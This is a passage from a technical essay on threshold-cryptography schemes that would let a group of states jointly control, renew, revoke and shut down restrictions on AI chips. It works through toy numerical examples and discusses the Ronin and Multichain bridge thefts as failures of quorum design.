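With the probabilities used above, a rule requiring all three trustees succeeds 73% of the time, and a 2-of-3 rule succeeds 97% of the time. But the 2-of-3 rule also raises the chance that an attacker gets enough keys from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 140. It gives up the original aim too, because any two trustees can now read the votes together. Commenters on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed this out, and one proposed five trustees with a threshold of three. Under that rule, no two trustees could have read the votes on their own, and the votes could still have been decrypted after the loss of any two keys.

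The association lost about a month. If states lost a command key in the same way, the devices would accept no further commands. The states also couldn't be sure that the loss was accidental, because a government that wanted to paralyse the treaty could falsely claim to have lost its share. Each state can make an accidental loss less likely by keeping a backup of its share in a second vault, but this also gives a thief a second place to steal it from.

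### Several keys in one hand

All these probabilities assume that keyholders fail independently, and governments often don't. Suppose the five keyholders are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain and France are allies, so a 3-of-5 rule would let those three command the devices on their own. A 4-of-5 rule would require China or Russia to agree as well, but any two members, such as China and Russia, could then block every action.

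Shared suppliers have a similar effect without anyone conspiring. If three of the five governments keep their shares in the same model of hardware security module, and an attacker has a 5% chance of knowing a flaw in it, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting enough shares to meet a 3-of-5 threshold, compared with about 0.1% when the equipment is independent. The same goes for a shared software library, cloud company or maintenance contractor.

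Two thefts from cryptocurrency companies show how few independent parties can make up a quorum in practice. Both companies ran bridges, which hold customers' money on one payment network and issue matching tokens on another. Fortune (2022) reported that Ronin, the network behind the online game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine validators (computers that approve transactions) before its bridge released money. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine.

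Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) describes how the attackers got the fifth signature. They deceived a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message and used that employee's access to reach the company's four validators. Another validator belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf, to help with a rush of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attackers used it to get the DAO's signature.

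On 23 March 2022 the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis’ Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* puts the total at roughly $625 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for spotting large withdrawals and learned of the theft six days later, when a user couldn't take money out. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation.

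If an attacker had a 5% chance of compromising each of nine independent validators, the chance of compromising a 5-of-9 quorum would be about 3 in 100,000. If a single break-in gave the attacker four of the nine, the chance would rise to about 1 in 90, because the attacker would then need only one of the other five. With the forgotten permission, breaking into Sky Mavis was enough, so the chance would be 1 in 20.

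Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blames the theft on the small number of validators. That seems only partly right, since a hundred validators run by one company would have been no safer. The notice says the threshold was only five because some validators had been falling behind the network and the company didn't want them to hold up transactions. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight of nine, which meant any two validators could block a withdrawal.

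At Multichain, the second company, the quorum was in effect one person. Multichain also ran a bridge, and it used multi-party computation to divide the signing keys among several servers. Published accounts do not attribute the company's collapse to the flaws in its threshold software described earlier. According to the company's statement, which Binance (2023) reposted, Chinese police took away the chief executive, Zhaojun, on 21 May 2023. The server operators then found that their access no longer worked. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in.

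On 7 July someone moved customers' assets to unknown addresses. The statement mentions a login from Kunming, China, but doesn't identify the person. Two days later Zhaojun's sister moved most of what was left, which the team said was to preserve it, and the police detained her as well. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts the first transfer at about $130 million and the second at $107 million. The company then closed. Whoever controlled that one account could make the servers sign or stop them from signing, so the account was both a quorum and a blocking set.

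Fantom Foundation, a customer, sued Multichain in the Singapore High Court, arguing that the terms of use had promised servers "incapable of one-person control" (*Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, 2024). Multichain did not defend the case, so the court never tested that account of the facts. It awarded Fantom about $2.2 million.

A treaty could have the same weakness if a small member let an ally run its signing machine, or if several members rented space in one data centre. The devices would still count five keyholders, even though fewer parties might control the keys. Before choosing k, the states would need to find out who operates each machine, who can log in to it remotely and who supplies its software. Any permission to sign for someone else should expire on a fixed date, so that nobody has to remember to cancel it.

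### Rules that tell members apart

A plain k-of-n rule treats all keyholders alike, so it can't require a quorum to include both sides of a conflict. Simmons used the term "compartmented" for rules that do require this, and his treaty with two Russian and two American signatories is an example. For the five permanent members, a compartmented rule might require two of the three Western allies and at least one of China and Russia. Under both this rule and 4-of-5, neither side can act alone. With the earlier probabilities, the compartmented rule works 96% of the time, compared with 92% for 4-of-5. But it is easier to attack because three stolen shares can be enough, and an attacker succeeds in about 7 cases in 10,000.

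Such rules are easy to build from parts already described. In *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons (1991) considers a treaty between the United States and three allies. The United States wants a veto, and the allies want a guarantee that nothing happens unless at least two of them agree. Simmons constructs his schemes from points, lines and planes, but ordinary Shamir shares also work. The key 11 from the running example can be split into 6 + 5. The United States keeps the 6, and the allies share the 5 under a 2-of-3 rule. The line 5 + 10x gives them the shares 15, 8 and 1.

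If Allies 1 and 3 agree, they compute 10 × 15 + 8 × 1 = 158, which is 5 modulo 17, and adding the American number, 6, gives the key, 11. All three allies together know the 5, but without the American number the key could still be anything from 0 to 16. The United States and a single ally can't narrow it down either. No dealer is needed, because the United States can pick its own number while the allies create theirs by distributed key generation. Modulo 103, the public parts 8⁶ and 8⁵ equal 9 and 14, and their product is 23, the same public key as before.

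For signing, the states would have to adapt the software, because the FROST specification covers only plain k-of-n rules. It may be simpler to give each side its own joint key and have the device require both signatures. If the device instead receives a list of national signatures, it can check the compartments directly with a few extra lines of code.

Simmons also described multilevel rules, in which senior members count for more. In his example, either two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open a bank vault. Splitting the combination separately for each group would achieve that, but then one vice-president and two tellers couldn't open the vault together, which the bank would probably find absurd. Shamir proposed giving senior people more shares. If each vice-president holds three shares, each teller holds two, and opening the vault takes six, then two vice-presidents have enough,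 as do three tellers. One vice-president and two tellers also have enough, with seven, but one vice-president and one teller have only five.

Simmons disliked this method because the most senior people have to look after the most secret material, and he designed schemes in which everyone's share is the same size. That mattered when officers might have to memorise their shares, but a government with a signing machine can easily store a few extra 32-byte shares.

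Weighted shares can reproduce some complicated political rules. A Security Council resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If each permanent member held seven shares, each of the other ten members held one, and the threshold were 39, the five permanent members would need any four of the others to reach it. If one permanent member refused, the remaining fourteen states would have only 38 shares. The match isn't perfect, because in the Council's practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. With shares, not signing has the same effect as voting no, unless the treaty provides for a signed abstention and the device can count it.

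States can also choose rules that don't rely on weights or compartments. Simmons counts five possible rules for three participants and twenty for four, treating rules that differ only in which member is which as the same. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki had proved that secret sharing can enforce any rule in which adding a member to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient. Their method splits the key separately for each sufficient group that needs all its members. Suppose A and B may act together, or B and C, or C and D. The dealer splits the key three times, so B and C hold two pieces each while A and D hold one each. Benaloh and Leichter used this rule to prove that some rules can't be enforced unless at least one member's share is larger than the secret.

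Simmons regards the method more as proof that a scheme exists than as a practical construction, because the number of groups can grow exponentially. For a rule that requires any 10 of 20 states to agree, the method would produce 184,756 groups and give each state 92,378 pieces, whereas Shamir's scheme would give each state one share. Negotiators who want a joint key should therefore look for a rule that can be expressed as a few thresholds.

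### Who should approve new rules for AI chips?

Aarne and Petrie apply this kind of reasoning to flexHEGs, the proposed tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips. In their basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any new set of rules. Each set expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current rules. Smaller states could share one approver's place as a bloc and control its key with their own k-of-n rule.

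The argument for requiring unanimity is that it protects against abuse. New rules would pass only if every major power believed the risk was real, so no group could use them to advance its own political aims. But the most risk-tolerant state would then decide how much risk everyone runs, and adding more states makes it likely that one of them will tolerate even more risk. More states also take longer to agree, which is a problem because AI changes quickly.

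The main alternative is to require a supermajority of votes. Some states might have more votes than others, and a large company might even have one. Aarne and Petrie object that the winning side could write rules to throttle a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, or to force a state that leads in AI development to share its technology. They see no clear way to guarantee neutral rules, and expect major states to insist on enough votes to block any change.

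They say a state needs n − k votes for a veto, which is one too few. If there are ten votes (n) and a change needs seven (k), a state with three votes leaves exactly seven for the others, so it needs four to have a veto. Vetoes can also make small states irrelevant. Suppose the threshold is still seven, two major states have four votes each, and two small ones have one each. The major states can pass anything together, and either can block anything, so the small states' votes never matter. Raising the threshold to nine would force the major states to win over at least one small state.

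The case for supermajorities is that a single powerful state should sometimes be outvoted. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this could help prevent a concentration of power, and that governments might agree to it if they were sufficiently unsure which of them would be outvoted. This argument is more persuasive for middle powers than for the United States or China, each of which can easily imagine the others voting to restrict its chips.

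A baseline ruleset would limit what a state could lose in a disagreement over new rules. If the state rejected them and its current rules expired, its chips would fall back to permanent rules that still allow ordinary, smaller-scale computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but expect it to be very hard to build into early devices. Major states would probably still refuse to let a vote shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. Another safeguard would allow rules only to be loosened over time. This would prevent abusive new restrictions, but also justified ones in response to evidence of a new danger.

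The number of approvers needed to extend the current rules is a separate question. If one signature is enough, no state can threaten to make everyone's chips lock down by refusing to sign. But a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules existed. If nearly everyone must sign, a few states can threaten a lockdown to get what they want. The most dangerous case is a state that has secretly freed its own chips from control and then refuses to renew anyone else's.

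With five approvers and unanimous consent to new rules, a threshold of three for extensions balances these dangers. Three states would have to break their word to secretly extend the old rules, and the chips would lock down only if three refused to extend them. Aarne and Petrie point out that with only three approvers and a threshold of two, two can gang up on the third. They add that some people might welcome some hostage-taking if it forced others to share the benefits of AI or to accept more safety. One could even give every approver a full veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should have the consent of all major powers. They find this most feasible if the veto covers only chips used for research and development, so that a dispute doesn't also stop critical services.

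If new rules need k of n signatures and an extension of the old rules needs e, at least k + e − n states must sign both. For example, if four of five states must sign new rules and three must sign an extension, at least two must sign both. With thresholds of three and two, the groups may not overlap, so the two states that lost a vote could openly extend the old rules for themselves. The sum of the two thresholds should therefore exceed n. Even then, an extension can remain secret. Chips can report which rules they are running, but an owner might claim that some chips were lost in transit. Hardware that stops a state from signing two conflicting versions still needs research.

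### A quorum for each action

Different actions call for different quorums, because in some cases the greater danger is a wrongful command and in others it is that no command arrives. The following thresholds are one reasonable choice for five states whose devices can restrict AI chips:

| Action | If the wrong states act | If nobody acts | Greater danger | States required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
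| New firmware | They can free their own chips or cripple a rival's | Old rules and security holes remain | Action | 5, or 4 if the states accept having no veto |
| Licence renewal | Outdated rules last a few months longer | Chips stop working | Silence | 3 |
| Log decryption | Secrets escape for good | An accusation stays unresolved | Action | 4 |
| Emergency shutdown | A rival's AI industry stands idle | A dangerous system keeps running | Silence at first, action later | 2 for a three-day pause, 4 for anything longer |

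Renewals need a low threshold because they are frequent. If each state has a 10% chance of missing a given deadline and licences last three months, renewals would fail more than once a year under a 5-of-5 rule, about once in three years under a 4-of-5 rule, and about once in thirty years under a 3-of-5 rule. A good baseline ruleset would make a missed renewal less harmful, so the states could accept a higher threshold.

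New firmware can usually wait for a missing signature, unless it is an urgent repair. It is still safer to keep the high threshold for all firmware and have every state ready to inspect repairs quickly. If fewer states could approve repairs, they could label a change to the rules as a repair, and the device couldn't detect this because both arrive as new code.

Log decryption shouldn't require all five states, because the accused state could then refuse to let its own records be opened. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the other four could open them, but a single ally of the accused could still prevent it. A 3-of-5 rule would remove that ally's veto but also let three rivals read a state's secrets on a weak pretext. If the device encrypts each record under a separate key, as suggested earlier, the states can open the disputed record without exposing the others, which makes a lower threshold easier to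 accept.

An emergency pause is the only action here that just two states can approve. With the earlier probabilities, an attacker would control two shares in about 2 cases in 100. That risk would be too high for firmware but may be acceptable for a pause that ends automatically after three days. The device would have to limit how often pauses can recur, because otherwise two states could keep a rival's chips off indefinitely by ordering one pause after another.

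The thresholds also affect one another. If renewals need three of five states, any three can shut down every chip by declining to renew, so requiring four for a long shutdown protects the chips only until their licences run out. Lowering the renewal threshold to two would require four states to refuse before the chips shut down, but it would also let two cheating states extend old rules in secret. The firmware threshold should be at least as high as all the others, because firmware contains the other thresholds. If firmware needed only three approvals, any three states could install a version that let them read all future records, whatever the rule for decryption.

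With a list of national keys, the device can require different numbers of signatures for different types of command. A joint key has only one threshold, so the states would need a separate joint key for each action, and two for shutdowns. Each state would then have to guard five shares and replace them whenever the membership changed.

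## How are shares refreshed, and how is a state's share revoked?

### The patient thief

A treaty could last for decades, which would give a thief a long time to collect shares. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a spy agency that steals one share a year has the command key in the third year. If the agency has a 5% chance each year of stealing any given share, its chance of getting three of the five in a single year is about 1 in 1,000, but over twenty years it is about 75%.

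*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how keyholders can replace all their shares at regular intervals without changing the key. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so the thief has to steal k shares within one interval. In the paper's example, a weekly refresh cuts the time for the thefts from five years to one week. A yearly refresh would cut the spy agency's chance over twenty years from 75% to about 2%, and a monthly one would cut it to about 1 in 5,000.

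### Adding zero

In the running example, the private key 11 is the starting point of the line 11 + 5x, and the three states hold the shares 16, 4 and 9. To refresh the shares, the states add a random line that starts at zero. If this line is 7x, the shares change as follows, modulo 17:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| Value of 7x | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| New share | 6 | 1 | 13 |

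The new shares lie on the line 11 + 12x, which has a different slope but still equals 11 at x = 0. States 1 and 3 use the same Lagrange coefficients as before and compute 10 × 6 + 8 × 13 = 164, which is 11 modulo 17. A thief with State 1's old share and State 3's new one would compute 10 × 16 + 8 × 13 = 264, which is 9 modulo 17, the wrong key.

The slope 7 must stay secret from everyone, because anyone who knew it could convert a stolen old share into the new one. Each state therefore picks its own slope and privately sends every other state the value of the resulting line at the recipient's point. For example, the slopes 2, 6 and 16 add up to 7 modulo 17. State 3 receives 6 from State 1 and 1 from State 2, and gets 14 from its own line. These values add up to 21, or 4 modulo 17, so State 3 adds 4 to its share.

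A dishonest state could change the private key by using a line that doesn't start at zero. If State 1 used 1 + 2x instead of 2x, the private key would become 12, and the devices would reject every signature made with it. Feldman's commitments prevent this. State 1 publishes 8², which is 64 modulo 103, as a commitment to its slope. State 3 then checks that 8 raised to the value it received equals 64³, which is 9 modulo 103. The correct value, 6, passes because 8⁶ is 9. The line 1 + 2x would have given State 3 the value 7, which fails because 8⁷ is 72. If a state is proven to have cheated, the others continue without its line.

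The states have to finish or cancel any signing session before a refresh, because a signature that mixes old and new shares is invalid. A government with a backup share in a second vault has to replace the backup too, and destroy the old copy. A refresh doesn't stop an intruder who is still inside a state's machine, because the intruder can read the new share. Herzberg and colleagues assume that each keyholder can expel an intruder once it has noticed one, for example by restarting the machine with clean software.

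Their guarantee holds if, in each interval, the attacker controls fewer than k keyholders and fewer than half of all keyholders. A keyholder that the attacker controls during a refresh counts in both the interval before it and the interval after it. A 3-of-5 agreement can therefore tolerate two dishonest or compromised states in each interval. *Communication-Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Dynamic Groups with Dishonest Majorities* (Eldefrawy, Lepoint and Leroux, 2019) addresses groups in which most members may be dishonest.

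The keys that protect messages between the states also need replacing. In the scheme by Herzberg and colleagues, each keyholder generates a new key pair at every refresh and signs the new public key with the old private key. A thief with the old private key could announce a false replacement, but the real keyholder would announce its own, and the conflict would reveal the theft.

### Restoring a lost share

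Suppose a fire destroys State 3's share, 13. If States 1 and 2 sent State 3 their shares, 6 and 1, it could extend the line to its own point and recover the share, but it could also compute the private key. They therefore disguise their shares by adding a random line that is zero at State 3's point. State 1 contributes x − 3 and State 2 contributes 3x − 9, which sum to 4x − 12. Modulo 17, this line has the value 9 for State 1 and 13 for State 2, so they send State 3 the disguised shares 15 and 14.

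State 3 draws a line through these two values and finds 13 at its own point, where the disguise has no effect. Extending the line to zero would give 16, which is not the key. State 3 can check 13 against its public share, 8¹³, which the others have on record.

Recovery requires k other keyholders with working shares. It would not have worked in the cryptographers' election, where all three trustees had to take part. The helpers must also verify the requester's identity, since an impostor claiming to be State 3 would receive a working share.

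A share can also be corrupted without anyone noticing, for instance by an intruder. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, the keyholders therefore compare their records of all the public shares before each refresh. The majority's record counts as correct, and any keyholder whose record of its own public share differs from it gets its share restored. A state whose machine was switched off during the last refresh can catch up the same way.

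### Passing the key to new members

A refresh keeps the same members and the same threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, showed how to change both. One of their examples is the United Nations, whose membership has grown several times over, so a majority now requires many more states. Another is a group in which an enemy has permanently taken over some members and is close to taking over more. Refreshing wouldn't protect such a group for long, but the group could redistribute its shares with a higher threshold.

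Suppose State 3 leaves the example treaty and State 4 joins. States 1 and 2 hold the shares 6 and 1 and are enough for a quorum. Each treats its share as a secret and splits it among the new members. State 1 uses the line 6 + 3x and State 2 uses 1 + 7x, so State 4 receives 1 from State 1 and 12 from State 2. State 4 combines these with the Lagrange coefficients for States 1 and 2, which are 2 and 16:

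2 × 1 + 16 × 12 = 194, which is 7 modulo 17

States 1 and 2 calculate their new shares in the same way and get 10 and 9. All three new shares lie on the line 11 + 16x, so any two of the new members can sign with the key 11. Nobody has reassembled the key. If States 1 and 2 had used parabolas instead of lines, the new threshold would have been three.

Resharing works better for Schnorr-type keys than for RSA keys. RSA keyholders must not know the modulus for the exponents, so they can't reduce their results modulo that number, and Desmedt and Jajodia found that the shares get longer with every resharing.

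Their basic protocol assumes that the old keyholders are honest. If State 1 split the number 7 instead of its real share, 6, the new members would hold shares of the wrong key. Feldman's test would not reveal this, because the pieces of 7 would be consistent with one another. Wong, Wang and Wing's *Verifiable Secret Redistribution for Archive Systems* fixes this by having the new members also check the old shares against the public key. State 1 must publish 8⁶, which is 9 modulo 103, and State 2 must publish 8¹, which is 8. The new members compute 9² × 8¹⁶, which is 23 modulo 103, the treaty's public key. If State 1 had split 7, it would have published 8⁷, which is 72, and the result would have been 30 instead of 23.

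This test shows that someone lied, but not who. Wong and colleagues calculate how many times the group may have to restart with a different set of old members, and the maximum for a 3-of-5 rule is nine. States could avoid most of these restarts by giving the new members a signed record of every old member's public share. The new members would then see immediately that State 1's should be 9, not 72.

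Wong and colleagues still assume that every new member is honest. *An extended verifiable secret redistribution protocol for archival systems* (Gupta and Gopinath, 2006) aims to relax that assumption, and *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) allows almost half of each group to be dishonest. When one 3-of-5 group replaces another, two dishonest old members and two dishonest new ones could pool four shares during the handover, one more than they need to recover the key. CHURP therefore raises the threshold to five during the handover and lowers it again afterwards. It was designed for payment networks with large, changing groups of computers, but governments that trust new members no more than old ones need the same protection.

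| Method | What can change | Assumption about honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Herzberg and colleagues | Only the shares | Fewer than k keyholders, and fewer than half, are dishonest in each interval |
| Desmedt and Jajodia, basic version | Members and threshold | Everyone follows the protocol |
| Wong and colleagues | Members and threshold | At least k old members and all new members are honest |
| Maram and colleagues | Members and threshold | More than half of the old and of the new members are honest |

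### What no state can prove

All of these methods depend on the keyholders destroying their old shares. In the example, State 3 held the share 13 when it left. If State 2 secretly kept its old share, 1, the two states can compute the private key as 3 × 1 + 15 × 13 = 198, which is 11 modulo 17. The later refreshes and resharing cannot take the key away from them.

Desmedt and Jajodia show that old shares become useless even if some states secretly keep theirs, as long as a blocking set of states erases its own. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three states form a blocking set, because the two remaining old shares are too few to use the key. But no state can prove that it has erased its share, because even if inspectors watch it crush its signing machine, it can't show them that it never made a copy.

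A former quorum that kept its old shares after a refresh can still sign commands, and the devices will accept them because the devices' root public key hasn't changed. Refreshing is a good defence against outside thieves, who can't stop honest states from erasing their old shares, but it is a weak way to remove a member, because the states that must erase their shares may include that member's allies.

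### Changing the keys inside the device

To make an old key useless to anyone who has a copy, the states have to change which keys the devices accept. If the devices hold a list of national keys, the current quorum signs a new list that omits the departing state. If the devices hold a joint key, the states create a new one by distributed key generation and sign its public half with the old key. This is called key rotation, and it doesn't work if the manufacturer has permanently fixed the public key in the chip.

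Rollback protection stops the device's owner from undoing an update by restoring the old list. The device keeps a version number in secure memory and compares it with the number of anything it is asked to load. Once it has moved from list 7 to list 8, it rejects list 7, even though the signatures on that list are still valid. Aarne and Petrie point out that without this protection, an owner could have a chip certify that it was running the latest rules and then secretly switch back.

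Rollback protection doesn't make anyone install the new list. A state could wait until all the others had updated their chips and then be the only one able to break the new rules for a while. Petrie and Aarne propose expiring licences, each with a minimum version number, which would limit how long a state could do this.

The length of the licence sets the delay. If licences last three months, a chip that received one the day before the states published a new list can keep running for three months without applying that list. Shorter licences reduce the delay but make more work for operators. For the firmware's expiry dates, Aarne and Petrie suggest perhaps one month at first, while engineers are still finding bugs, and longer once the firmware is stable. The periods might have to shrink again if AI began to change faster.

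A chip can receive a licence without an internet connection, because someone can bring the licence on a disk. For data centres that isolate their chips for security, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. The chips could then receive licences as often as necessary without gaining a way to send secrets out.

The chip also needs a reliable way to measure time. It can use a secure clock or count its own working cycles, but a cycle counter stops when the chip is off. A licence for 90 days of operation would last 180 days if the chip ran for half of each day. An owner could also leave chips unused for years and save their licences for when they would be valuable. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk. A clock that keeps running while the chip is off seems better for revocation, because the states want the old list to expire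 on a known date.

Devices in storage are the hardest to update. Suppose a chip spends five years in a warehouse and still has list 7 when the treaty has reached list 12. Its licence has expired, so it won't run until it gets a new one. It can catch up by installing lists 8 to 12 in order, each signed by a quorum from the list before it. The secretariat therefore has to keep every signed list, even after the states have destroyed the keys that signed it. But until the chip has caught up, it will accept a licence from the old quorum of list 7.

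A monitoring station that only sends reports needs no licence. If its reports show an outdated key list, the states can treat those reports as unverified until someone updates the station.

### Simmons on taking authority back

Simmons dealt with a similar problem in his 1989 paper. In his example, the commander of a missile battery releases information during an alert that lets any two officers launch. After the alert, the commander may want to take this power back without giving the officers new shares.

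Simmons concluded that the code the missile accepts and the piece of information the commander releases must both change each time, even if nobody used the delegated power, because two officers could have worked out the code during the alert and written it down.

For example, using sums modulo 17, suppose the launch code is 11, the officers' shares combine to 5, and the commander releases 6. Any two officers can now compute 5 + 6 = 11. After the alert, the missile's code changes to 3. The officers may remember both the 5 and the 6, but these still give 11, which no longer works. In the next alert the commander releases 15, and the officers use their same shares to compute 5 + 15 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17.

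Simmons described two ways to change the code. It could change automatically with time, such as once a day. Alternatively, the missile's controller could store a list of codes, only one of which works at a time, and a recall order would switch it to the next code. The controller would then display a number that could be obtained only by carrying out the recall, and the officers would send it back as proof.

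An expiring licence resembles the daily code, and a version counter resembles the stored list. The proof of recall is also worth copying, because states can't prove that they have destroyed a share. A verification device could use its identity key to sign a statement that it has moved to list 8 and will no longer accept list 7. States that trust the device would then have proof that it has stopped accepting the old keys.

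The same approach could suit temporary powers under a treaty. If the states let an inspection team command certain devices during a visit, the team's authority should expire automatically on a fixed date, and each device should confirm that the authority has expired.

### A state leaves a 3-of-5 agreement

Suppose five states control AI chips through key list 7, which contains one key per state. Any three states can sign a new list or a licence, and licences last 90 days. State 5 announces that it is leaving.

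The remaining four states first have to choose a new threshold. They choose 3-of-4, because under 2-of-4 two states could command everyone's chips. Misuse still takes three states, but two can now block a command instead of three. If each state is unavailable 10% of the time, as assumed earlier, a quorum is available 95% of the time instead of 99%.

Each of them then generates a new key pair, and list 8 contains only the new public keys. If they kept their old keys, State 5 could add its signature to a later proposal that States 1 and 2 had signed and States 3 and 4 had rejected, and any chip that still had list 7 would count three valid signatures. With new keys, such a chip would find only State 5's signature valid. Each command should also name the key list it is meant for.

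At least three of the four remaining states sign list 8 with their old keys. They don't need State 5's consent because the original rule requires only three signatures for a new list. If it had required four, all four remaining states would have had to sign, and if it had required five, State 5 could have vetoed its own removal. A treaty that requires unanimity for new firmware therefore needs a separate, lower threshold for removing a member. The device must be able to distinguish a removal from a firmware update, so a removal should be a short command that can only delete a key.

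Suppose list 8 is ready on day 14. From then on, the four states sign licences only with their new keys, and each licence names list 8 as the minimum. A chip must install list 8 before it can recognise these signatures. The last licences under list 7 expire on day 104. By then, every working chip should have either installed list 8 or stopped.

If State 5 refuses to install a list that gives it no say, its own chips stop by day 104, or fall back to a baseline ruleset if they have one. Leaving the treaty would then mean losing much of its AI industry, and a government would consider this before joining. The treaty could instead promise a departing state a final command that lifts the restrictions on its chips, but then the restrictions would last only as long as each state wanted them. Negotiators have to settle this before any device leaves the factory, because a departing state has little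 reason to agree to anything.

The four states next ask every registered chip for a signed statement of its list number. Suppose 9,940 of 10,000 chips report list 8 and 60 don't answer. Some may be broken or in storage, but State 5 or another owner may have hidden others. Inspectors have to look for these 60, because they are the only chips that can still be commanded with the old keys.

To use them, State 5 would need two of the other old keys. If at least three of the four remaining states destroy theirs, State 5 can't get two. If two states secretly keep theirs, they and State 5 can issue new licences to the missing chips. The danger grows if more members leave. After three departures, the former members could command any chip that still had list 7 without help from the remaining members.

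With a joint key, resharing among the remaining four states is good enough when a member leaves on friendly terms. After a hostile departure, the states should replace the key in the devices. If they only reshared it and two of the four kept their old shares, those two and State 5 could command all 10,000 chips, not just the missing 60.

After these steps, State 5 can still decrypt its share of the key for every record that a device sealed before the departure. It needs two more shares to open a record, so the other four states should open or re-encrypt the records they need and then destroy their old decryption keys. If at least three of them do so, State 5 can't assemble a quorum, even if it copied the sealed records before it left.

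### If the command key is lost or stolen

If one of five states loses its national key, the others can sign a new list that includes the replacement. If it loses its share of a joint key, they can restore the share. They should do this immediately, because under a 3-of-5 rule a third loss would leave too few states to sign a new list, and each chip would stop when its licence ran out.

If a thief has only one share, the states can refresh the others so that the stolen share no longer works with them. Once the thief has k shares from the same interval, refreshing is useless and the states have to replace the key in every device before the thief does. The thief can also sign a key list, and could give it the highest possible version number so that devices would reject every later list from the states. Devices should therefore accept only the next number in the sequence. This slows the thief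 down but doesn't guarantee that the states will replace the key first, because the thief can sign one list after another.

States can prepare for loss or theft of the command key by having the factory install a second root public key used only for recovery. They could split its private half or replace it with separate national keys, as with the command key, but would store it in different vaults. A recovery command would install a new key list and override anything signed with the command key. Recovery commands would need their own version counter, which someone who stole the command key couldn't advance. Hash-based signatures would suit the recovery key because states would rarely use it and a weakness in the command key's algorithm wouldn't affect it.

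The recovery key is at least as powerful as the command key, so it needs a high threshold, though not a unanimous one. A 4-of-5 rule would still work if one share were lost, and it would let four members remove a hostile fifth.

If the devices have no recovery key, or the states have lost it too, the states must replace the hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a new generation of AI chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years from launch to make the previous one obsolete for frontier development. If a thief had the command key, the old chips would accept the thief's commands during that time, and the states could only disconnect the chips or stop trusting their reports.

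## Could a tampered device act without the states' consent?

### Checks and missing secrets

A quorum rule works only if the device checks the signatures. A state that has the device in its own data centre can try to alter the hardware so that it skips the check and accepts any command. If it succeeds, the device will obey commands that the quorum never signed, even though the states' keys are still safe in their vaults.

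The vault that Ingemarsson and Simmons describe has the same weakness. Its lock compares the numbers that the controllers enter with a stored combination, so a burglar who drills out the lock doesn't need the combination. But if the owner has encrypted the papers inside, using the combination as the key, the burglar can get through the door but can't read them. The lock enforces the rule by a check, while the encryption enforces it by a missing secret, something the action needs and the equipment doesn't contain.

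An attacker may be able to defeat a check without cutting a circuit. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, the start-up procedure in which a chip verifies the signature on its firmware. The attacker replaces the firmware, restarts the chip and disturbs its power supply at the exact moment of the check. On an unprotected chip, this can make the check wrongly pass. A common defence is to repeat important steps and compare the results.

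People found similar ways around the controls on American nuclear missiles. Launch crews had to turn two keys, several metres apart, within a few seconds of each other. Bellovin's *When your security is too secure* reports that launch officers worked out how one person could do it, by fastening a spoon to one key and pulling it with a string while turning the other. A code that the officers didn't know was supposed to prevent this, but Bellovin's earlier slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), report that the code was at first 00000000, which anyone could guess.

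The slides are mainly about permissive action links, the coded locks on the weapons. Bellovin had only unclassified sources, and infers that the vital secret is not inside the lock, so nobody can learn how to arm the weapon by taking the lock apart. How the code works is guesswork. It may operate switches between the power source and the detonators, with a tamper-resistant skin to stop anyone from wiring around them, which would make it a check. It may instead decrypt part of the weapon's internal program, which would make it a missing secret. Bellovin doubts that designers could hide much in the timing of the explosives, because modern weapons detonate at only two points and so have few timings to conceal. A missing secret can protect an action only if the action depends on information that an attacker can't easily work out.

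### Threshold decryption

Threshold decryption lets states that want to use missing secrets release one secret without exposing the key that protects all the others. In *Threshold cryptosystems*, Desmedt and Frankel (1990) proposed a practical method in which an outsider encrypts a message with an organisation's public key, without knowing who its members are or how many must agree to read it. The members then use their shares of the private key to decrypt the message without revealing the key itself. The original version relies on a dealer, but distributed key generation makes one unnecessary.

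The method uses ElGamal encryption, which relies on the same arithmetic as Schnorr signatures. In the running example, the joint public key is 23, the private key is 11, and States 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 16, 4 and 9. Suppose a device wants to seal the number 30 so that any two of the states can read it:

1. **Encryption.** The device picks a random exponent, say 3, and computes 8³, which is 100 modulo 103. It also raises the public key to the same power and gets 23³, which is 13. This number is the mask. The device multiplies the secret by the mask, and 30 × 13 leaves 81. It stores the pair (100, 81) and erases the exponent, the mask and the secret.
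2. **Partial decryption.** Each state in the quorum raises 100 to the power of its share. State 1 computes 100¹⁶, which is 34, and State 3 computes 100⁹, which is 93.
3. **Combination.** Anyone can combine these results using the Lagrange coefficients for States 1 and 3, which are 10 and 8. The result, 34¹⁰ × 93⁸, is 13, so the states have recovered the mask.
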